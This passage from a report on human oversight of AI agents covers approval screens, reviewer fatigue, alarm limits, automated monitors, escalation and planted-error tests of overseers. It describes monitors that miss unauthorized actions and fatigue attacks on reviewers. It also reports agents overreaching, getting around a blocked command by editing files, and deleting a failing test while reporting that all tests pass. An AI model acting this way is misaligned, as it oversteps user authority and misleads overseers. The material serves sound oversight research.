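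Participants also wanted to know which sources the agent had not consulted. This is harder to display, because the list of unvisited websites is endless. HANSEL, the interface that Zhang and colleagues built, partly solves this by picking out the web pages on which an answer depends and opening them as live pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. When an agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars near a Philadelphia museum from memory, HANSEL had no pages to list, and the empty list would have alerted a user. But the language model that selects the pages found only 86 percent of those that human readers had marked as evidence, so a page may also be missing because the model overlooked it.

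In an experiment with 14 people, half of the agent's answers were wrong. In one case, the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. With the HANSEL interface, a participant could see the wrong place name on the page, change it and get the correct results immediately. With the ordinary interface, people often repeated the whole search in their own browser.

On tasks that participants got right, checking took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They corrected 68 percent of the wrong answers with HANSEL and 61 percent without it, a difference of only two answers out of 28, but their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL. The participants knew the researchers wanted correct answers and were watching them, so they may have checked more than they would at home.

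### Does more transparency add workload?

Researchers call an automated system transparent if its users can see what it is doing, why, and what will happen next. Reading this information takes effort, but it can save users the effort of working it out themselves.

The US Army study, which tested the switching of automation, also gave the aviators an extra panel in half of the sessions. It showed their estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would engage or disengage. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and harmed multitasking, and they recommend leaving such panels off during demanding phases of flight.

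The study's figures make this conclusion doubtful. The aviators rated their workload about the same with and without the panel (p = 0.765). The printed averages for multitasking efficiency are higher with the panel (0.76 and 0.83) than without it (0.62 and 0.64), and the aviators also answered questions about what would happen next better with it. Only their understanding of the current situation was worse with the panel. Either the table or the summary must contain an error, so the study is weak evidence for hiding information from operators.

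An earlier review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), points the other way. Across 17 experiments, about half of them military, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals. Results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the existing display. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but in some experiments it made no difference or made them more inclined to agree with the automation.

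These experiments involved drones, vehicles and cockpits. For AI agents, the approval-screen study gives a clearer indication that extra information increases workload. The average workload rating rose from 27 with the short description to 44 with the full log, and organizing the same facts around their effect barely lowered it. The statement saved people a few seconds of piecing the facts together, but they still had to read the evidence.

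### When explanations make checking cheaper

An explanation can help an overseer by making an AI's output easier to verify, regardless of how convincing the explanation is. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* notes that experiments published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021 and Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 suggest that explanations can increase overreliance, the acceptance of wrong output, unless they make verification easier.

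In the earlier example with a 1 percent error rate, a check was worth $4, so the developer should skip it if it costs $4.50 of her time. An interface that makes checking 22 percent faster, as HANSEL did, lowers the cost to about $3.50, so she should check.

Now suppose a look costs $3, so it is worthwhile at first. The agent adds a fluent account of its careful work, and the developer halves her estimate of the error rate. The look now seems worth only $2 to her, so she skips it. The real error rate hasn't changed, because the agent would have written much the same account if its work had been wrong. One Magentic-UI participant was persuaded in this way, accepting a wrong answer because "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

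Some HANSEL users treated the evidence pages as a starting point for their own checks, while others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the steps they expected and accepted the answer without asking whether those steps were right. Links to evidence make checking easier only for users who open them and know what would count as an error.

### Design rules

The experiments support a handful of rules for designers, some much better than others.

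| Design rule | Result | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Show the exact action together with the user's restriction and the earlier steps | Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0 to 32.5 percent | 20 per screen |
| State the combined effect of the steps and link it to the records | Unsafe approvals fell further, to 24.2 percent, possibly by chance | 20 per screen |
| List assumptions and missing information separately from the agent's plan | People judged 65 percent of wrong answers correctly, compared with 39 percent for a flowchart, but on different tasks | 12 |
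| Let people open the evidence as the agent saw it | Successful checks took 130 seconds instead of 168, with no clear gain in accuracy | 14 |
| Ask the user before changing the mode | Scores for understanding were 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 | 24 |
| Judge a new screen by the errors people catch, not by their confidence | Confidence in missed errors rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7, while catches stayed at 13 of 24 | 12 |

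In the approval-screen study, the final Magentic-UI study and the HANSEL experiment, half of the requests or answers were wrong. Errors are much rarer in real use, and nobody has tested whether people would keep using these screens carefully after a hundred correct results. The display may also matter less than when and how often the user gets involved. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate computers. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected how well they corrected them.

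For the deleted discount test, a screen that followed these rules would quote the developer's request to fix the failing test and name the file the agent is about to delete. Above the buttons, it would state that after the deletion no test will check whether a customer can use a code twice. To generate that warning, the software would have to determine what each test is for, which is harder than tracking where a file came from.

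## Deciding which actions and alerts reach a person

A warning that no test will check the discount code helps only if the developer is still reading when it appears. Every request she answers before then takes some of her attention, so someone has to decide which actions are worth her attention.

### Attention as a budget

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two safeguards for the same coding agent, one that sends a human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer in the second case may be approving everything, including the one dangerous action, even though sending more actions for review looks safer.

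Turan simulated this trade-off. Simple rules or a language model give each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer who tires:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r(n) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after n reviews, and C is the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, half of them around the 50th review, and one in five from the 65th on.

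If the threshold for sending actions to a reviewer is too high, dangerous actions run without review, but if it is too low, the reviewer gets so many that they become too tired to catch the dangerous ones. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is sent |
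|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, and sending 64 percent lets through about 35.

No person took part in the simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. The formula also leaves out rest, so the simulated reviewer never recovers. The 64 percent figure isn't a sensible target for ordinary work, because two thirds of the actions in this set were dangerous and the risk scores separated them poorly from the safe ones.

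The trade-off itself doesn't depend on those details. Suppose a reviewer receives D dangerous actions a day and catches a share r of them, and one more request would lower that share by d. If the extra action has a chance q of being dangerous, sending it is worthwhile roughly when

q × r > D × d

The left side is what the reviewer gains by seeing the extra action, and the right side is what they lose on the others. If there are four dangerous actions a day, the reviewer catches 50 percent of them, and each extra request lowers that rate by one percentage point, then q has to exceed about 8 percent. Sending the reviewer an action with a 2 percent chance of being dangerous would therefore make the shop less safe, even though 2 percent is not negligible.

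In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If a filter sent a reviewer a hypothetical 90 percent of dangerous actions, and so few harmless ones that the reviewer stayed fresh, the filter and reviewer together would stop about 15.3 percent of the dangerous actions (0.90 × 17). Without the filter, a reviewer tired from checking every action would stop about 5 percent.

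The filter would still slightly increase the share of dangerous actions caught if it passed on only 30 percent of them. But even a perfect filter couldn't raise that share above 17 percent, because a fresh reviewer catches no more than that. Fatigue may not explain the whole gap between the two rates.

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's limits by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious policy that sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent 26 percent began to fail only after about 100.

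Which actions deserve attention depends partly on the reviewer's judgment. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated too, but real colleagues could well differ as much about whether an agent should install a software package without asking.

### Alarm limits in control rooms

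For decades, refineries and chemical plants have limited the alarms their operators receive. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. A British industry association published guidance on alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. Together they give plants alarm targets for each operator.

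| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | About one alarm every ten minutes, or 150 a day, with about twice that as the most an operator can manage |
| Floods of more than ten alarms in ten minutes | Less than 1 percent of the time |
| Share of alarms by priority | About 80 percent low, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high |
| The ten most frequent alarms | No more than about 5 percent of the total |

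The rate targets alone would not help the online shop much. Its monitor raises 5,090 alerts a year, or about 14 a day, far below the limit. Even a prompt before each of the agents' 100,000 actions a year would come to 274 a day, which is just about manageable by this standard. But the developer has other work, and nearly all of her alerts require no action.

Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must signal a condition that requires a timely response. Before an alarm goes into use, a team writes down its likely cause, what happens if the operator ignores it, what the operator should do and how long they have. For a deleted test, the team might write that the agent probably couldn't get the test to pass, that faulty code may reach customers, and that the developer should open the diff and restore the file before the next release. For a deleted temporary file, the team would have no response to write down,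 so the deletion belongs in a log.

An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequences are and how little time the operator has to respond. If most alarms are high priority, as they were at Milford Haven, the label doesn't help operators choose between them.

Plants also look for the few alarms that cause most of the load and repair or remove them. An operator can silence a nuisance alarm temporarily, which the standard calls shelving, but the system records this and the alarm comes back. A coding agent's "don't ask again" button serves the same purpose but has no time limit. An approval that expired at the end of the day would spare the developer nearly as many prompts and would not still apply a year later.

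These targets come from experience in control rooms and apply to agents by analogy. A plant has a fixed list of alarms that engineers can review one by one, whereas an agent can produce commands that nobody has listed. A team overseeing agents would therefore have to write responses for kinds of action, such as deleting tests or contacting customers.

### Alerts that give a likelihood

An alert's priority reflects how much harm a problem would do, but not how likely the problem is to be real. Some experimental systems therefore replace the single alarm with several levels, such as amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one.

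Suppose the shop's monitor can divide its 5,090 alerts into 300 red ones, 75 of them real, and 4,790 amber ones, 20 of them real. As before, a check takes three minutes, costs $3 and catches 80 percent of errors, and a missed error costs $500.

| What the developer checks | Time | Errors caught | Loss prevented, minus the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 255 hours | 76 | $22,730 |
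| Red alerts only | 15 hours | 60 | $29,100 |

Checking a red alert is worth $100 on average, while checking an amber one is worth only $1.67. If there were only one alert level, the overseer couldn't tell them apart, and her best choice would be to check them all.

Experiments with people have had mixed results on whether graded alerts help. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had participants keep a marker on target while judging whether a set of numbers indicated a signal. Alerts that conveyed the likelihood of a signal, by color or synthetic speech, could improve how participants divided their attention without necessarily adding to their load. In 2014 Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded with single-level alarms, also while people did two tasks at once. People with graded alarms trusted the system more, followed its alarms more often and did better at both tasks. They did best when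 they could also check the underlying data. But in 2007 Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots watching for conflicting air traffic did no better with three levels of alert than with two.

These were simple laboratory tasks with frequent alerts, and none involved AI agents. Graded alerts also depend on a correct estimate of likelihood, which is harder to provide than it seems. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor on a test set in which half the actions are dangerous, and 95 percent of the actions it flags there are dangerous. At the shop, where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 1.9 percent of flagged actions would be. A developer who sees "95 percent likely" will find that nearly every such alert is false and will soon stop believing the number.

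### Rules that people write in advance

Users could save attention by deciding once for a whole class of actions. Yan tested this in an experiment with 113 people, none of whom had a professional software background. In a simulated day, an agent handled email, an airport trip and some paperwork. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

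One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand and sent ten of them to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

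| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who used their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between own rules and model review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

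Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" can't be the whole explanation, because people who reviewed each action were in effect under an "ask" rule for everything. The difference was that the rule writers approved prompts more often. If they had approved them at the other group's rate of 40 percent, they would have blocked about 61 percent of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. Perhaps they relaxed because they felt their rules had already protected them, but the study didn't test why.

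Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant welcomed it. All 31 rule writers who got the prompt let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Reading bank transactions is harder to excuse, yet 15 of 23 approved it. Participants also had none of their own money or messages at stake. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, but the gap was at least as large among the people assigned at random.

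In the group with model review, the model sent every overreaching action to a person and removed nearly half the prompts, yet people blocked no more of these actions than when they had to answer all 18 prompts. Answering 18 prompts took only a couple of minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to build up, so there was little fatigue for the filter to reduce. Removing prompts can restore attention that people have lost, but it can't help if they lacked the judgment to answer well from the start.

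Yan suggests showing users, before they choose "ask", which actions would come back to them and how often. The software could also propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient, and ask the user to confirm them. A reversible action could go ahead after a short countdown, and the user could cancel or undo it. Participants' impressions would be a poor guide to which of these works, since they reported feeling highly in control under all three designs.

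### Monitors that read first

A company can also have a monitor read everything and pass only a few cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal agents. The system starts with activation probes, small detectors that read signals inside a model as it works. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow. People respond last, and the system is meant to let them intervene before an incident escalates.

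LLMBase, summarizing OpenAI's account, reports that an earlier version of the monitor read whole conversations, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output. Two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response, investigated possible problems. About 1,000 conversations, many of them from deliberate tests, triggered moderate-severity alerts that required human review, and none reached the highest level. The monitor also flagged every conversation that employees had reported. That is reassuring but not a demanding test, since employees can report only what they notice.

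A monitor can prevent harm if it checks each action before the action runs, as Claude Code's classifier does. If it finishes checking after the agent has deleted a database, the people it alerts can only limit the damage.

Speed is one argument for automated first review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, lists ways that systems of many agents can fail, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. Monitors also don't get tired, as the experiment with paid testers showed. And developers can improve a monitor once they know what it misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's classifier with synthetic dangerous actions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the original version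 had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught.

Some companies combine the two kinds of review. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who built a filter before Claude Code had one. It approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. An engineer at the software company Gusto lets the classifier handle ordinary work but checks each action by hand when an agent can change live systems. Anthropic published these customer stories about its own product, and they show how people divide the work but don't measure how well the division performs. Even with a filter that approves 90 percent of actions, an agent that takes 500 actions would send 50 to a person, and after that many prompts Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 percent of dangerous commands.

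### What monitors fail to pass on

A monitor is most useful where the difference between safe and dangerous actions is clear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's classifier on cases where that difference is unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for work that keeps software systems running. In each request, the user's aim is clear but some limit is not, such as which files a cleanup should cover or how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 253 actions that changed something while working on these requests.

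The system missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized, partly because Claude Code let the agent edit files within the project without review. As a result, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a cleanup was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file, and the system missed 93 percent of unauthorized actions in such tasks.

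The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did read. It blocked 29.7 percent of the unauthorized actions and 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorized.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, and they note that their result doesn't contradict the 17 percent miss rate that Anthropic measured on real dangerous actions. They also ran the test in April 2026, before Anthropic's later improvements. Anthropic had warned at launch, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Still, a person could contribute most in these cases, since the user knows what she meant by "clean up the old files" and the classifier has to guess. If the classifier is confident in its guess, it doesn't ask her.

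A second check adds little if it misses the same actions as the first. A monitor built on a model similar to the agent's may misread a request the same way the agent does, and a reviewer who sees only the monitor's summary has only the monitor's reading to go on. Monitoring may also get harder as models change. OpenAI now monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company, but reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

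Even a good monitor can't flag problems in work it never reads. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026.

Reviewers have no direct way to notice such gaps, because they see only what the monitor flags. A day with no flags could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed everything. Reading a random sample of unflagged actions can reveal that a monitor has broken down completely, but it can't confirm that the monitor catches rare errors. The shop's monitor leaves 94,910 actions unflagged each year, five of them dangerous, and a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5 percent chance of including one. If the developer finds none, she can conclude with reasonable confidence that fewer than 0.3 percent of unflagged actions are dangerous. But that limit is about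 285 dangerous actions, nearly three times as many as the agents actually take in a year.

### What an escalation path needs

Escalation means passing an action or alert to a person, or to someone with more authority or expertise. It needs a particular person to receive it. If the shop's alerts go to a channel that six developers can read, each may assume that another is dealing with them. A rota that names one developer for each shift, and a second in case the first doesn't answer, makes clear who should respond.

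The recipient also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, such as the software's own record of the deletion, the original request and a way to open the file.

The developer on duty must also be able to stop the agent without first persuading a manager, for example with a switch that withdraws the agent's access to live systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a larger intervention, in which the company paused access to a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model had failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI restored limited access after building new evaluations, adding monitoring of whole runs and giving users more visibility and control.

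Human reviewers can catch an agent's action, as one did in an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026. But one catch isn't enough to establish how often reviewers catch such actions, because that also depends on how many they missed.

Every escalation also needs a time limit, because waiting times grow much faster than the number of alerts. Suppose 12 alerts an hour reach one reviewer, each takes four minutes on average, and both arrivals and checking times vary at random. The reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, and the standard formula for a queue of this kind is

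average wait = busy share / (1 − busy share) × average checking time

The average wait is 16 minutes at 12 alerts an hour and 56 minutes at 14, when the reviewer is busy 93 percent of the time. The two extra alerts make review too slow, on average, for decisions needed within half an hour, even if the reviewer is as careful as before.

If no one responds before the time runs out, the software needs a default. It should keep holding an action that nobody can undo, such as sending customer records to another company. For an easily reversible action, going ahead and keeping a copy of the old version may be better than leaving the agent idle all night. Stopping can also be unsafe. An agent that halts halfway through moving the shop's orders to a new database could leave some orders in neither place, so the safe default there is to finish the current batch or restore the old database.

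For the deleted discount test, the shop could hold the release while the agent keeps working. The developer on duty would get the alert, along with the diff and her colleague's original request. If she didn't answer within 30 minutes, the alert would go to the second developer. The old version of the shop would stay online until one of them decided.

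## Training overseers and testing whether they would notice

A developer on duty may get the right alert, with the diff attached and plenty of time to review it, and still approve a deletion because she has never seen an agent cover up a failure. Training could show her examples beforehand, and planted errors could test whether she would notice a real cover-up.

### Warnings compared with experience

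Many AI products carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether warning people that an automated aid can fail works as well as letting them experience its failures. They taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. Half of the students then trained with an aid that worked perfectly. The other half trained with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenters made sure these students knew about the misses.

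In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only been warned that the aid could miss faults, 80 percent failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22 percent of the warned students and 18 percent of the trained students failed to respond in time. The warned students had learned about as much from the first miss as the others had learned in training, but most of them had failed to respond to that fault in time.

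The training did not help with a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid correctly raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had instead used wrong diagnoses in training, also with 24 participants. People who had experienced these errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not check the system more often when the aid raised no alarm.

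*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training can still help without preventing it entirely, and a drop from 80 to 18 percent would be worth having even if it covered only one kind of failure. That drop was measured in small groups of students working with a simple aid, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for people who oversee AI agents. If the pattern holds, a developer who has been fooled by a deleted test will look for deleted tests but may still believe an agent's wrong account of why a payment failed. She would need to experience a failure in each thing she relies on, including the alerts, the test results and the agent's summaries.

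### Training that pilots can't predict

Airline pilots practice emergencies regularly, but they often know which one is coming. Steve Casner and two colleagues tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies they had practiced before. The pilots responded well when the emergency began as it does in training. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely.

In 2018 Landman and colleagues tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated small twin-engine propeller aircraft that most of them did not know well. Each flew 14 practice runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. Half knew in advance what would fail and practiced the same failure several times in a row. The other half got the failures in mixed order, with different winds and timing, and before each new pair of runs they knew only that something would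 go wrong. This second group took longer to identify the failures during practice.

In the main test, one engine slowly lost power during takeoff and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practiced each problem separately but had never had to land with both. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air.

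The pilots also faced a problem unrelated to their practice, an airspeed display that gradually fell below the true speed. Those with unpredictable practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unpredictable practice helped pilots apply what they knew to a new combination of failures, but there is no good evidence that it made them better at handling surprises in general. The tests came soon after half an hour of practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

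A similar course for people who oversee agents would give trainees a mixed set of changes, most of them fine, and ask them to work out which were wrong and why. It would not teach each kind of fault in a separate session, with deleted tests in one and faulty refunds in the next.

### Making rare errors seem common

Searchers can also get practice during the work. In the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for rare weapons in luggage got occasional bursts in which half the bags contained a weapon, with feedback after each answer. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), they remained more willing to report a weapon after a burst ended. They had apparently judged how common weapons were from the bursts, since they got feedback only then.

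The extra targets can also be spread out instead of coming in a burst. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 ordinary displays. In one part of the experiment, the students also saw 50 extra displays with feedback, either together in the middle or scattered throughout. Students found more of the ordinary Ts with both arrangements, and neither was clearly better. False alarms hardly changed, whereas Wolfe's bursts had raised them.

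A later eye-tracking experiment suggested that this works because people look earlier at items that resemble the targets they have been seeing often, rather than because they search more of each display. The researchers concluded that the extra targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback.

This would be hard to copy. With the scattered displays, a quarter of everything the students saw contained a T. To reach that proportion in the online shop, where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone would have to plant about 33 errors for every 100 real actions. A short burst before an important review might be practical. A few planted errors a week are more useful for measuring how often overseers catch errors than for keeping them alert.

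### False guns in real luggage

Many countries require airports to plant false threats. Threat image projection, which Becker and colleagues describe, inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. Managers can follow each screener's results, and screeners who score below a set standard in a month must take remedial training.

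An airport knows which guns its screeners found but usually not which ones they missed. With planted images, it knows exactly how many threats there were, so it can count how many the screeners missed. Screeners also see these images during normal work, when they may be tired or busy, rather than in an exam they have prepared for.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets into a breast screening task did not increase the share of real targets caught, compared with having two people screen. An organization that can afford only a second reviewer or planted errors therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants to catch errors or to measure how many it misses.

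### Planting errors in an agent's work

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose a similar test in which errors are planted in the work of AI agents. They call these errors canaries and suggest that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. An employer would have to plan this more carefully than an airport does. A false gun exists only on the screen, but a planted error in software could reach customers if someone approves it.

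The shop could base its errors on real incidents and near misses. One change might delete the discount test, another might ignore refunds, and a third might present an estimated price as one the agent had found. The shop should also pair each error with a similar but harmless change, such as deleting a test for a feature it has dropped. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every deletion. Someone who doesn't review the shop's changes should try to find the errors first, because a miss can't be used to judge a reviewer if the screen doesn't show the evidence.

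The shop would hide an error in a copy of a real change and show it on the usual screen at a random time. The agent's summary has to look normal too, so a change that deletes the discount test should come with the usual report that all tests pass. Reviewers should know the program exists but not which changes are planted. Small clues can spoil the test, such as the same colleague's name on every planted change.

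The copy must have no access to customers or live systems. Once the reviewer answers, the software should withdraw the planted change, whatever the answer, and block any release that still contains one. The shop should plant nothing during a real emergency, when minutes spent on a false problem could do harm.

A reviewer should get feedback right after her decision, including the line that revealed the error and a check that would have caught it. The programmers in the silent-error experiment caught more errors after seeing their first results, although practice may also have helped. After the feedback, the reviewer has to review the original change again, since she may have stopped reading when she found the planted error.

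### Learning the wrong lesson

People may learn to find only the errors that their employer plants. Becker and colleagues tested this with 160 students who looked for two rare targets, a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, the students found more of that letter but no more of the other. They also found somewhat more of a letter that appeared in only a fifth of the extra displays. An employer that plants only deleted tests should therefore expect little improvement in catching faulty refunds, and would be wise to plant many kinds of errors.

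Another approach is to teach people what is normal. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognize 14 categories of permitted items instead of threats, and could then search simulated bags effectively. This approach suits unforeseen errors. However, agents' acceptable actions vary far more than the contents of cabin bags. A developer could learn what the routine removal of an obsolete test looks like, but not what every acceptable change looks like.

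Planted errors can also make an agent seem worse than it is. If one in 1,000 of the agent's actions is dangerous and the shop plants ten errors for each real error, the reviewer sees about 11 times as many errors as the agent makes. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an automated aid's failures influence people more strongly than its successes. A reviewer might start to reject good work. By the formula for the best threshold, she would even be right to object more readily while errors are that common. Telling her each month how many of the errors were planted would help her judge the agent fairly.

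She may also come to distrust her employer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results for performance reviews. A reviewer whose bonus depends on her score also has a reason to look for signs that a change is planted, and spotting those signs is a different skill from finding errors.

### Scoring an overseer

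A catch rate means little without the false alarms. Suppose two developers each review 30 planted errors and 40 harmless twins.

| | Planted errors caught | Harmless twins rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 24 of 30 (80%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2.5 |
| Developer B | 27 of 30 (90%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 1.8 |

The last column gives each developer's sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

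Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. Developer B catches more errors but is worse at telling them apart from harmless changes. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would give the extra training to the wrong developer.

Confidence should be scored separately because reviewers use it to decide when to ask for help. After each decision, the developer can state how sure she is. If she says "95 percent" for 40 decisions and 30 of them are right, her accuracy is 75 percent, so she is overconfident by 20 points and will probably ask a colleague for help too rarely. This result applies to the test's mix of errors and twins. Her approvals would be right far more often in ordinary work, where errors are rare.

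For running agents, the score should also include the time between the first visible evidence of a problem and the overseer's intervention. Averaging this time leaves out the problems she never acted on. If she stops seven of ten planted problems before they would cause harm, after about four minutes, and ignores the other three, her average response time looks excellent. A better measure is the share she stops before harm would occur, which here is 70 percent.

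Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching whether reviews take less time while the approval rate stays the same. This may mean that the reviewer is paying less attention or that she has become more skilled. Planting errors can help to tell which. If her reviews take half as long and she catches as many planted errors as before, she has probably become more skilled.

### What a perfect score proves

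Suppose a developer catches all 30 planted errors. If her true miss rate is m, the chance of such a perfect run is

(1 − m)³⁰

With a miss rate of 10 percent, she would still have about a 4 percent chance of catching all 30. The chance is 5 percent at a miss rate of 9.5 percent, so that is the upper limit on her miss rate at 95 percent confidence. After n trials without a miss, this limit is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

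| Planted errors, none missed | The true miss rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

With one miss in 30, the limit rises to about 15 percent, and with two misses to about 20 percent. At two planted errors a week, a test of 30 takes 15 weeks and a test of 300 takes almost three years, by which time the agent, the screen and perhaps the developer will have changed. Ten developers could get through 300 in 15 weeks, but this would measure the team as a whole, and one careless reviewer among nine careful ones could go unnoticed.

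Comparing two screens takes even more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new screen raises the catch rate from 60 to 80 percent, a company would need about 80 planted errors for each screen. This is one reason studies with 12 or 14 participants could seldom show whether an interface helped people catch more errors.

The arithmetic also works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. A developer who catches 300 deleted tests has shown almost nothing about how she would handle an agent that sends customer records to the wrong company.

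### Losing the skill to check

An overseer who scores well on a test may get worse over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens the skills it requires. People who hand over work have fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge, and beginners may never acquire these skills. They add that companies may use people's approvals to train later agents. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for sounding confident, which would make errors even harder to notice. The researchers present this feedback loop as a risk and have not shown that it happens.

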